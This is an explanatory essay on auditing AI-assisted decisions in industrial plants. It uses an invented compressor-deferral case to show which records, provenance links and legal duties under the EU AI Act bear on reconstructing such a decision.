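# Auditing AI-assisted decisions in industrial organisations: what an audit trail of model outputs can and cannot show

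## What does it mean to audit a decision that an AI system helped to make?

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation makes with the help of a computer model's output. In industry, these decisions concern machines, materials and procedures: whether to overhaul a pump this month, whether to scrap a casting, how hot to run a kiln, or what to tell the technician in a maintenance instruction. The model may contribute only one number on a screen. If the pump later breaks, or an insurer or regulator asks about the decision, someone has to audit it, which means working out how it was made and whether it was made properly. Much of the evidence comes from the audit trail, the time-ordered records from which someone can reconstruct what happened and who did it.

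### Evidence and criterion

Auditors use the word "audit" more narrowly than its everyday sense of any close inspection. ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and for judging how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, such as those in a law, a contract, a company policy or a work instruction. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach a finding of either conformity or nonconformity.

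An auditor with excellent records but no criterion can therefore describe what happened but cannot judge whether it was right or wrong. Collecting records is also not auditing by itself. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, applies this point to software that gathers compliance evidence automatically. The software's output is only an input to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a procedure for correcting faults.

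ISO wrote its guidelines for audits of management systems, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives. The guidelines allow other kinds of audit, provided that the auditors give special thought to the objectives and to the competence the work needs. An audit of one AI-assisted repair decision is one of these other kinds, and it needs unusual competence because the audit team has to understand both the machine and the model.

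### The system, the process and the single decision

An auditor can examine the AI system itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses the term "criterion audit" for an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a given law or standard. For a model that predicts breakdowns, the auditor might check how many past failures it would have predicted on machines of the same type. The result describes the model's performance over many cases.

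An audit can instead examine the firm's process for using the model. The auditor asks who may change the settings, how the staff who act on the model's recommendations are trained, and what happens when an engineer disagrees with the model. This kind of audit is closest to the management-system audits that ISO had in mind.

A third object of audit is a particular decision, made on one day about one machine. Findings about the model or the process do not settle whether that decision was sound, because a model with a good test record can still be badly wrong about one compressor, and a well-run process can contain one careless approval. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, report a proposal by Mökander and colleagues to audit language models at separate governance, model and application levels. These levels concern things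 that last, namely an organisation, a model and a product built on the model. A decision is an event, so the auditor cannot test it directly and has to reconstruct it from whatever traces it left.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call for records that support review of both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it was used for or in its designers' assumptions. They write about decisions on people, such as welfare and credit decisions, and draw on English administrative law. Applying the argument to plant equipment goes beyond their text, but it seems safe to do so because the argument doesn't depend on the decision being about a person.

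### Where the output ends and the decision begins

Cobbe and colleagues also distinguish automated processes that produce a decision directly from those that produce information a person then uses to decide. Industrial systems do both, and where the line falls between them depends on the kind of output.

An AI model may produce a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of a breakdown within some period. Software compares the score with a threshold and issues a recommendation, such as "repair now", if the score reaches it. People choose the threshold, which is usually stored in ordinary program settings outside the model, so the score alone does not determine the recommendation.

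A class, such as "defective" for a photographed part, looks more like a decision than a score does. But the software often assigns the class by comparing a score with a threshold, and doesn't display either. If a sorting arm throws out every part classed as defective, no one decides about each part individually, because the people who connected the arm to the camera decided in advance to reject them all.

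The operator may accept, alter or ignore a proposed change to a setting, such as raising the kiln temperature by four degrees. Some firms let the control system apply such proposals automatically within fixed limits, in which case the human decision is the choice of limits.

It is harder to separate the model's part in a decision from the person's when the model drafts text than when it produces a number. An engineer who changes three words of a drafted procedure and signs it has adopted all the other words too, whether or not she read them closely. Drafted text can also be copied into other documents. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues who copied AI-generated content into their work without a record of where it came from and what steps it passed through. In such a case, the auditor may not learn that a model had a part in the decision.

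Finally, there are agents, programs in which a language model calls other software over several steps and can, for example, open a work order or buy a spare part. An agent's output is itself an action, so any human decision came earlier, when someone set the agent's permissions. According to the trade publication TechTarget, a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

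### An invented case: the compressor

In an invented case, a model uses sensor data to estimate a gas compressor's failure risk at 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.40, so the system recommends deferring the overhaul. A language model writes a summary for the shift manager, who approves the deferral after 14 seconds. Someone had raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 three weeks before the approval. The compressor fails nine days after the approval.

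The firm keeps an output log, the narrowest form of audit trail, which lists what the system returned and when. For this compressor on this day, the log contains the word "defer" and a time. The entry is genuine and unaltered.

With the same compressor, readings and model, the system would have recommended an overhaul under the old threshold of 0.30, because the score was 0.31. Somebody had raised the threshold to 0.40 three weeks earlier, so the system logged "defer". That entry depends as much on the change to the threshold as on the model's assessment of the machine, but a reader of the log would naturally take it for the model's assessment alone.

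Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 can reflect a new estimate of costs. Suppose that the score is a true probability *p*, that an overhaul costs *C* and would prevent the breakdown, and that a breakdown costs *B*. Deferring the overhaul then costs *p* × *B* on average, so the overhaul pays for itself when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. A threshold of 0.30 suits a plant where a breakdown costs about 3.3 times as much as an overhaul, and a threshold of 0.40 suits one where it costs 2.5 times as much. But the number 0.40 doesn't show whether the person who raised the threshold had a new estimate of costs, thought that the model overestimates risks, was short of overhaul crews, or mistyped a digit.

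The breakdown also does not show by itself that deferring was wrong. If the score is sound, roughly three in ten compressors with this score will fail within the period it covers, and a firm that defers at 0.31 has accepted that risk, knowingly or not. The auditor's finding depends on the criterion. The decision conforms to the rule "defer below the threshold in force". If the firm also requires the head of maintenance to approve every change of threshold in writing, the log does not show whether this was done. If managers must look at the vibration trend before they approve a deferral, the log does not show whether they did, although an auditor who learned of the 14 seconds would have good cause to ask.

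### Four meanings of "why"

In the compressor case, "Why was this decided?" can have at least four meanings, and a full answer to the question in one sense may leave it unanswered in the others.

An engineer may want to know why the model turned these readings into a score of 0.31 rather than 0.12 or 0.55. The answer would describe the computation, and might be that the bearing temperature affected the score a great deal and the oil pressure hardly at all. The language model's summary needs a separate explanation. The log does not explain either output, since it does not even contain the score. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that any trail assembled from logs is evidence of how a system behaved, not of how it reasoned. He proposes systems that record each step of their reasoning as they run, though he argues for this design more than he demonstrates it.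 His benchmark of 11 health-insurance appeals measured how often the system was right and whether its errors reached a human reviewer, which leaves open how well the recorded steps match what the language model computed.

Someone else may be asking about the data, including which sensors supplied the readings, when they did so, and which maintenance history the model had. If a vibration sensor had worked loose the week before, the model could have computed 0.31 correctly from readings that misrepresented the machine's condition. Neither the word "defer" nor knowledge of how the model weighs vibration would reveal the loose sensor.

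An audit also has to consider the person's reason for the decision. Fourteen seconds would fit a manager who had inspected the compressor that morning and already made up her mind, one who trusted the summary, or one who wanted to clear the screen before the end of the shift. What she could have considered depends largely on what the screen displayed. TechTarget, writing about recruitment software, points out that a person may take the final action but start from a summary or a score instead of the raw record. If the summary left out the new threshold, the manager could not have considered it unless she knew of it from elsewhere. An auditor can ask her, but Azarang (2026) notes in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that auditing standards rank asking people as a weak form of evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting records or repeating the work.

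The last meaning concerns who approved the change to 0.40, whether that person had the authority to do so, and on what grounds they approved it. The approval came three weeks before the decision, when perhaps nobody was thinking about this compressor. The model had no part in it and, as far as the facts show, neither did the shift manager, who applied a rule she had not made. Even a very full record of the day of the decision could therefore miss it. Statement 4 of the Australian government's AI technical standard, which binds public agencies and not factories, lists who modified a system, under what authority and for what reason among the things an agency's audit logging may include.

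Firms seem especially likely to have no record of these organisational facts. Cobbe and colleagues use "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people responsible for a system do not think to record such facts, perhaps because they do not see that anyone will need them. They add that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. In the compressor example, investigators who had every score but no history of the threshold would probably look for the fault in the model.

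### Auditability, traceability and explainability

Writers on AI auditing often use the terms auditability, explainability and traceability, but they disagree on the boundaries between them. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards. They define explainability as making the technical and decision-making processes visible and understandable to people. Ojewale and colleagues describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

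Other works define these terms differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the auditability of agents as the requirement that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, which covers most of what others call traceability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* treats traceability and comprehensibility as one dimension, on the ground that both depend on the same organisational skill of knowing what the system does and being able to explain it. Combining them may be reasonable for judging how mature a firm is, but it hides a difference that matters when auditing a single decision, because one property can be present without the other.

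If the compressor firm keeps every sensor reading, model version and threshold change, with a name beside each change, the decision is traceable from end to end, even if the model is a neural network and no one can say why it returned 0.31. Verma and colleagues hold that such a system can be auditable without being explainable. The compressor example supports this view, because the auditor can check whether an authorised person approved the new threshold without examining the model. A simple rule such as "overhaul if vibration exceeds the limit" is easy for everyone to understand, but if nobody keeps the readings or the former limits, no one can establish a year later what the rule yielded on a given day or whether staff followed it. A firm can also have complete traces and little auditability, either because it never wrote down who may change a threshold, which leaves the auditor without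 a criterion, or because a supplier refuses an outsider access to the records.

Having many records does not guarantee traceability either. Azarang describes a software pipeline that released a new version of an AI system based on its test evidence. In all fourteen evidence records, the field that should have identified the tested version was empty, and the one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks did not flag the gap. He also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none that by default records a digital fingerprint of everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, the instructions and the configuration. This is a preprint by a single researcher, and the survey covers what vendors document, so particular firms may well have built something better.

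Azarang adds a stricter property to traceability, called justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step that someone took. A trace shows how things connect, while a check of justifiability can find that the step was not warranted. He wrote with software releases in mind, but a threshold is part of a system's configuration, and his conditions fit the compressor case closely. One of them fails when a firm reuses an evaluation after a change that the evaluation did not cover. If the compressor firm had tested its system at a threshold of 0.30 and approved it on that basis, those tests would not have covered the system that recommended the deferral, even though the model was the same.

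## Which records are needed to reconstruct such a decision?

To answer all four questions about the compressor, an auditor needs the decision record, meaning all the records that belong to one decision, from the sensor readings to what the maintenance crew did afterwards. The output log is only a small part of it. Some of the records date from the day of the deferral, and others are weeks or months older.

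### The model's part

A record of the steps a process took does not explain why it took those steps instead of others. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) makes this point about models that steer a computation and lists what else a reader may need: the model version, the exact input and its preparation, the model's settings, its confidence, the decision rule and the resulting action. The paper's examples come from simulations and laboratories, but a model whose score determines whether a compressor is overhauled now or later works the same way.

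Software usually prepares the raw sensor readings before the model receives them. It lines them up in time, fills gaps, drops values that look impossible and calculates summary figures, such as the average vibration over a day. Suppose the software treated a burst of high vibration as a sensor fault and dropped it. An auditor who had only the raw readings would see the burst and conclude that it had little effect on the model's output, when the model never received it. The firm therefore needs to keep the raw readings together with either the prepared values or the exact version of the preparation software.

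A name such as "compressor model, latest" does not identify a model version, because the firm may reuse the name after every retraining. Alnasir notes that a result can depend on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the definitions of its inputs, random seeds and the hardware. The threshold is not part of the model, so it needs its own dated record of changes.

The corresponding input for the language model that wrote the summary is the prompt, which contains the instructions and data the software sent. Many systems also search the firm's manuals and old work orders and add the passages they find to the prompt. The firm has to keep those passages as they were on the day, because a link to the manual will lead to the current edition. If the summary left out the new threshold, the prompt shows whether the language model had the information and omitted it or never received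 it. If the model never received it, the firm has to fix its prompt template, and testing the model would be a waste of time.

The output record should include the score and any measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the model gave a range of 0.25 to 0.37 around its estimate of 0.31. This range is entirely below the threshold of 0.40, so the uncertainty could not have changed the recommendation. But the range includes the old threshold of 0.30, so under that threshold a careful engineer might have asked for a second measurement.

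### The people and the plant

Cobbe and colleagues list what a system in use presented to its users, and how, among the records worth keeping. A stored summary does not show that it was on the manager's screen, since she may have had to scroll down or open a panel to reach it. The firm can save an image of the screen at approval, or it can save the data and the page layout version and rebuild the screen later. Rebuilding takes less storage space but works only while someone can still run the old display software.

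The record of the review should contain the reviewer's name and role, the time, the reviewer's choice and any changes the reviewer made to the text. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. If three shift managers share one login, for example, the record doesn't show which of them gave the approval.

A deferral's trace in the plant is easy to overlook because a deferral is a decision not to do something. The maintenance system shows whether anyone moved the work order, and the control system shows how hard the compressor ran during the nine days before it failed. If the operators ran it far above its usual load then, the readings behind the score of 0.31 no longer described the risk.

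The approvals of the model and the threshold are the oldest part of the record. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the usual tools for developing and running models often don't record who approved a change, on what conditions and why. They propose logging approvals as separate events, along with waivers, which allow a departure from the normal controls, and attestations, which formally state, for example, that a test is complete. Each event records who decided, why, what the decision applies to, any limits on it and the supporting documents. For the threshold, the event would show whether the new value applied to every compressor in the plant and whether anyone had tested the system at 0.40.

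The table sets out the whole record for the compressor.

| Record | Question it answers | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What did the vibration, temperature and pressure sensors report, and when? | Any chance of noticing that a sensor had worked loose |
| Preparation of the data | Which values did the model receive after cleaning and averaging? | The difference between a warning that the model weighed lightly and one that never reached it |
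| Model version | Which model computed 0.31? | The link to the model's test results, and the means to repeat the calculation |
| Settings and threshold | At what score would the system have recommended an overhaul that day? | The fact that the same score meant "overhaul" three weeks earlier |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What did the language model have to summarise? | The reason why the summary omitted the new threshold, if it did |
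| Output with its confidence | How close was the case? | The difference between a score of 0.31 and one of 0.02, since both give "defer" |
| Screen | What could the shift manager see before she approved? | Any basis for judging whether she could have noticed the problem |
| Reviewer's act | Who approved the deferral, when, and with what changes? | The name and the 14 seconds |
| Action in the plant | Who moved the work order, and how did the compressor run for the next nine days? | The means to separate the effect of the deferral from the effect of later operation |
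| Earlier approvals | Who allowed the model into use, who raised the threshold, and on what grounds? | A finding on whether the head of maintenance approved the change in writing |

### Four frameworks for choosing the records

No firm can record everything that bore on a decision, so someone has to choose where the record begins and ends. Published frameworks differ on where to set these limits.

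Cobbe and colleagues' approach, which they call reviewability, is the widest in scope. They divide automated decision-making into four stages with twelve steps. Commissioning covers procurement, the definition of the problem and impact assessment. Model building covers the collection and preparation of data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and investigation covers audit and disclosure. At each step the firm works out who may later have to account for what happened, and to whom. It then keeps information that is accurate, proportionate, relevant to that account and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. The framework does not prescribe a file format or a fixed list of fields. A compressor firm that followed it would start its records with the purchase of the system, perhaps with the acceptance criteria agreed with the supplier.

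Ojewale and colleagues come closer to specifying the records needed. Their audit trail is a single chronological series of events covering a language model's development, approval, deployment and operation. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An organisation can add rules for its sector, for example that every deployment in the trail must follow an approval. They also wrote a small software library that shows developers can add such a trail to common tools with few changes to their code, but they have not studied how auditors would use the trail.

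Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, observes that a system can take the right action on the wrong grounds. He distinguishes three kinds of provenance, or recorded origin. One of them, decision provenance, identifies the rules and facts that governed an action and separates them from documents that the software merely retrieved. A citation is sound if every record the system cites as its grounds is in force, authoritative and applicable. A summary that recommends deferral and cites an expired manual is therefore unsound, even if the current manual gives the same advice. A citation is complete if it includes every record that meets those conditions, which matters when the decision needs all of them.

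In Salas's scheme, execution provenance links each task to evidence of completion that someone other than the performer can check. A crew's note that it tightened a vibration sensor would need support, such as a new reading. Change provenance records which decisions depended on a rule or fact that has since changed. In the compressor case, if the firm withdrew the 0.40 threshold after the breakdown, it could use this record to find every other machine with a score from 0.30 up to 0.40 that is still running on a deferral.

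Salas tested these ideas with a program called MATRIX on small synthetic cases that he mostly wrote himself. In one test, he changed a rule halfway through the work. A full repeat and a selective repeat both brought the work up to date, but over three runs the selective repeat redid 3 tasks, compared with 18 for the full repeat. In another test, he applied a rule for spotting incomplete case files to synthetic files from outside the setting in which he had written it. On the first set, the rule caught every incomplete file but also blocked every complete one. A plant that copies another plant's list of mandatory fields could have the same problem, although one researcher's synthetic tests cannot show how often this would happen.

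The fourth framework is the auditability principle for AI agents that an international group of researchers and officials set out in 2026. Under this principle, the developer of an agent builds logging for inputs, calls to other software, parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs also include traces of the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The firm that deploys the agent adapts the logging to its own operations and protects the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their audit trails consistent.

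The proposals would treat the change of threshold differently. Ojewale and colleagues would have the firm log the new setting and its approval. Salas would add links from the threshold to every decision that depended on it. Reviewability would cover the change if someone had foreseen that an auditor might ask about it. The guidance for agents concentrates on what the agent does during a task, so a firm could follow it closely and still have no record of an approval given three weeks earlier. For a plant that relies on scores and thresholds, the proposal by Ojewale and colleagues seems the best starting point. Salas's links between rules and decisions are the most useful addition, although the evidence for his particular program is weak.

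### Linking the records

An auditor can hold every record in the table and still be unable to tell which threshold applied to which recommendation. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, provides a general way to record such links. It has three basic types: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects, in the definition reproduced by Dublin Core. The documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, quotes the other two definitions. An activity happens over a period of time and acts upon or with entities, while an agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. "Agent" is therefore broader here than in "AI agent" and includes people and organisations.

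Named relations link the three types. In the compressor case, the recommendation "defer" is an entity generated by an activity that compared a score with a threshold. That activity used two other entities, the score of 0.31 and the threshold of 0.40. The threshold of 0.40 derives from the earlier threshold of 0.30 through another activity, the change of setting, which is associated with the person who made it. Because an entity has fixed aspects, the two thresholds are separate entities, and the new one does not overwrite the old. The auditor can follow the links from "defer" back to the name of the person who changed the threshold.

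The PROV standard lacks some links that matter to an audit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, finds that PROV covers use, generation and derivation, but expresses some other relations that an agent's trail needs, such as invalidation, only in a weaker form. PROV does not directly express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on the content of both. A PROV record can therefore show that the language model's summary used the vibration trend, but someone still has to read both to find out whether the trend supports the summary.

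*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent and adds types for tool use and model calls. Each model call uses a prompt and a model, whose supplier and settings are recorded, and generates a response attributed to the agent. These records are in the same graph as the ordinary data and computing tasks, so a user can trace an agent's decision back to a sensor.

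One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores the predictions. An agent then sends the scores to a language model (GPT-4o) and chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next one, so an early error could spread through thousands of layers. With a graph that links these records, a user who finds a bad choice at one layer can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind it, and forward to every later layer it may have affected.

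Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran a workflow that imitates the one under development, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished. They show which questions the graph can answer, but not how often the system fails to record something. Their software stores only the agent's identifier and name, although the data model can also hold the versions of the agent's tools. One sample query, meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a choice, returns the scores, the physics result and the language model's response. That response may not give the actual reason for the choice.

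Alnasir points out that PROV-AGENT suits language-model agents better than classifiers and numerical models, which may have no prompt. The compressor firm uses both kinds of model. It could use PROV-AGENT for the summary and the plain standard for the risk score, as long as both graphs identify the machine and the decision the same way.

### Plant data, clocks and separate logs

Industrial plants usually keep their sensor readings in a process historian, a database for long series of measurements. To save space, these databases store less data than the sensors produce. A vibration sensor that takes 20,000 two-byte samples a second produces about 3.5 GB a day, and a plant may have hundreds of such sensors.

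Storing averages saves space but can hide brief high readings. Suppose a sensor reports vibration once a second, and in one minute it gives 58 readings of 3 mm/s and two of 12 mm/s. The average for the minute is 3.3 mm/s. An auditor who retrieves that figure a year later sees only low vibration, although the two high readings might have worried an engineer.

Another way is to store a reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.5 mm/s, a slow rise from 3.0 to 3.4 mm/s leaves only 3.0 in the historian. If the model took its data directly from the sensors and used 3.4, the auditor would still find 3.0, and a calculation from the historian's data might not reproduce the score of 0.31, even though nobody had altered anything. The simplest remedy is to store the values the model received alongside its output. For a model with 40 eight-byte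 numerical inputs, that takes 320 bytes per score.

Clocks that disagree cause a different kind of error. Suppose the AI platform's clock read 14:03:10 when it displayed the recommendation, and the maintenance system's clock read 14:03:24 when it recorded the approval. The difference is the 14 seconds that look bad for the shift manager. But if the maintenance system's clock was 10 seconds slow, she took 24 seconds, and if it was 10 seconds fast, she took only four. If it was 20 seconds fast, she approved the deferral before the platform displayed the recommendation, which would mean that something else in the record is wrong. An auditor should not rely on a short interval between two systems without knowing how far apart their clocks were. Firms can synchronise the clocks with a common time source and log the remaining difference. They also need to record the time zone, because the change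 from summer to winter time repeats an hour of local time.

The logs often belong to different departments. Operators run the control system, the maintenance department has the work orders, and the IT department or an outside supplier runs the AI platform. The same compressor may be K-201 in the control room, asset 40017 in the maintenance system and "comp_03" in the model's data. Without a table that links these names, and a record of changes to that table, an auditor has to match the records by time and guesswork. The core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose identify the model, dataset and deployment but not a machine or a work order, so a plant would have to add those. If a supplier will not share its logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish a signed reference to an event, with the model version and a few other harmless details. The firm could then connect the supplier's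 event to its own decision without seeing the rest of the log.

### The cost of keeping the inputs

Whether a firm can afford to keep the exact inputs depends mostly on what kind of data they are. A plant with 50 inspection cameras running day and night, each taking two 1 MB images a second, would collect 8.64 million images, or 8.64 TB, a day and about 3,200 TB a year. If the same plant made 20,000 calls a day to a language model, with 20 kB per call for the prompt and answer, the calls would add only 0.4 GB a day, and the images would take up 21,600 times as much space.

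A year of prompts and answers comes to about 146 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk, so the plant has little reason to discard any of them to save money. Confidentiality may be a reason, for example when the prompts contain a customer's drawings. Whether to keep images is harder to decide.

Keeping all the images lets an auditor look up any part, including one that passed inspection and broke a year later. Besides storing the images, staff have to index them, protect them and find the right one.

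The plant could instead keep every image of a rejected part and a random sample of the others. Suppose the system rejects 0.5% of the images, and the plant keeps 1% of the rest. It then stores 43,200 images of rejects and about 86,000 of accepted parts a day, which take up about 129 GB, or 1.5% of the full amount. If one accepted part in a thousand is defective, the day's sample will contain about 86 defective parts. To audit the system as a whole, inspectors can re-examine the sample and estimate how many defects the system misses. They couldn't make this estimate from the rejects alone, which would only show them good parts that the system had wrongly rejected.

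The same sample is nearly useless for auditing a single decision. If a customer returns a broken part, the chance that the plant still has its image is 1 in 100. The plant can improve the odds by also keeping images with scores close to the threshold, but the model may make a serious mistake with a score far from it. The plant can also keep every image for a short time before sampling. Keeping them for a week takes about 60 TB and helps with faults that appear within that week.

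Deleting the images and keeping only their hashes takes the least storage. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a different hash. At 32 bytes each, a day's hashes take up about 276 MB. If someone later produces an image, the plant can show that its hash matches the one in the record. But nobody can restore an image from its hash, so if every copy is gone, the hash proves only that a file with that hash once existed. The hashes also won't match if a program has saved the image again in a more compact format, even if the two versions look the same.

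The audit trail described by Ojewale and colleagues can hold hashes and shortened summaries that point to a fuller log with stricter access. This protects sensitive content and keeps the trail small, but the auditor depends on the fuller log being kept. For the language-model calls in the example, a firm should keep the full text and restrict who may read it. For the images, it is defensible to keep the rejects, a random sample and a short buffer of everything, as long as the firm accepts that it usually won't be able to reconstruct the inspection of a particular accepted part.

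### What firms log in practice

The published evidence of what organisations record in practice is mostly indirect. Azarang found gaps in what software platforms record by default, but did not examine individual firms. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments the facts about versions, settings and approvals are scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads. They illustrate this with scenarios about a bank and a health service, but do not count how many organisations are in that position. Cobbe and colleagues remarked in 2021 that many organisations appeared ill-prepared to disclose records when obliged to. These accounts agree, and they give an auditor reason to expect gaps, especially in records of approvals, but they do not show what share of factories keep, for instance, a history of their thresholds.

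### Do more records make a firm more accountable?

A firm could fill in every row of the table and still give a false impression of how carefully it supervised its decisions. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) question the assumption behind such files that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal. In the compressor case, the firm might give its insurer a year of sensor data and a thousand approvals, each with a name and a time. If the managers had approved all thousand recommendations without reading them, the file would still look like evidence of careful supervision.

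Cobbe and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They cite Ananny and Crawford's view that transparency can do harm, and add that too much information can make a process opaque. A firm may give an auditor too many records on purpose, or because it never considered what she would need. Indiscriminate recording can also leave gaps that nobody notices, because a very large collection looks complete. Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose selecting records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible for a given purpose. Like Ananny and Crawford, they look at the whole arrangement of people and technology, not only the model. They concede that even well-chosen records may not give a definitive understanding of a process, and that such records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

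This is a good reply to the complaint about volume, but a weaker one to the worry that a firm will choose the records that suit it. The firm that may have to answer for a decision usually also judges which records are relevant. Honest firms can choose badly too, through what Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. A firm can test its choice by picking an old deferral at random and asking an engineer who had no part in it to reconstruct it from the files. This can reveal gaps, such as a missing record of who set the threshold, before a compressor fails.

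## Which records do laws and standards oblige an industrial firm to keep?

For many AI-assisted decisions in industry, neither EU product law nor the new rules on AI require the firm to keep a record. The strictest duties apply to systems that protect people or property from harm, and drug makers have had rules on electronic records for decades. A firm that uses a model to plan compressor overhauls may not be subject to either those duties or the drug makers' rules.

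### Logs under the EU AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A power company that builds a model for its own use can be both.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system presents a risk or is substantially modified, and support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer during use.

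The Act doesn't list the data fields that would achieve this, as aai-institute's *record keeping* also points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. No such list exists for a safety system in a power grid, so its provider could leave out the name of the operator who accepted an output and argue that the log still serves its legal purposes.

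Threshold changes differ because they may count as a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose a high-risk system has a threshold of 0.30, and its provider assessed it for values from 0.25 to 0.35. Raising the threshold to 0.40 could then be a substantial modification, and a log that omitted the change would not serve one of its stated purposes. If the provider had assessed values up to 0.50, the case for logging the change would rest on the vaguer general duty to support monitoring.

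Article 19 of the amended AI Act obliges providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If a supplier hosts the model, it may control the log of the model's calculations while the plant controls only what its own software saved, so neither has the whole record.

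The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for industrial equipment. If a plant opens a turbine for inspection every four years and finds damage that a safety system should have prevented, logs from the first three and a half years may no longer exist. The provider would have trouble arguing that six months was appropriate for such a system's purpose, but the Act gives no other figure.

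The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, how much the different parameters matter, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the legal requirements. For a high-risk system delivered with a threshold of 0.30, it should therefore include the provider's reasons for choosing that value.

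The provider's documentation need not explain why a plant later chose 0.40, because the provider writes it before the sale. But a firm that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, including the documentation, and would then have to record its own reasons.

Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Staff must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But the article doesn't require staff to record why they accepted or rejected an output.

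### Which industrial systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. For industry, the most important entry there covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III also lists software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or monitors their performance.

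Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the term because the old definition risked covering more systems than the dangers justified. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system does not qualify if it serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

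Most maintenance assistants probably fall outside this definition. Suppose the compressor has a separate protection system that shuts it down when vibration gets too high. Wrongly deferring maintenance would then lead to lost production and a repair, and the assistant only helps the firm plan maintenance. The firm would find this classification harder to defend if it had stopped fixed inspections of the casing because it trusted the model, since a missed crack could then release gas near people.

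The definition mentions property, but the clause that covers otherwise excluded optimisation software when its failure is dangerous mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether a model is covered if its failure could wreck a machine without hurting anyone.

The same model on the same type of compressor needs closer examination if the compressor supplies a public gas network, because gas supply is on the Annex III list. Even then, the system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give that document to the authorities on request. An auditor at a gas company should also ask for it, since it contains the provider's account of how much influence the model was supposed to have.

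### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those in Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law.

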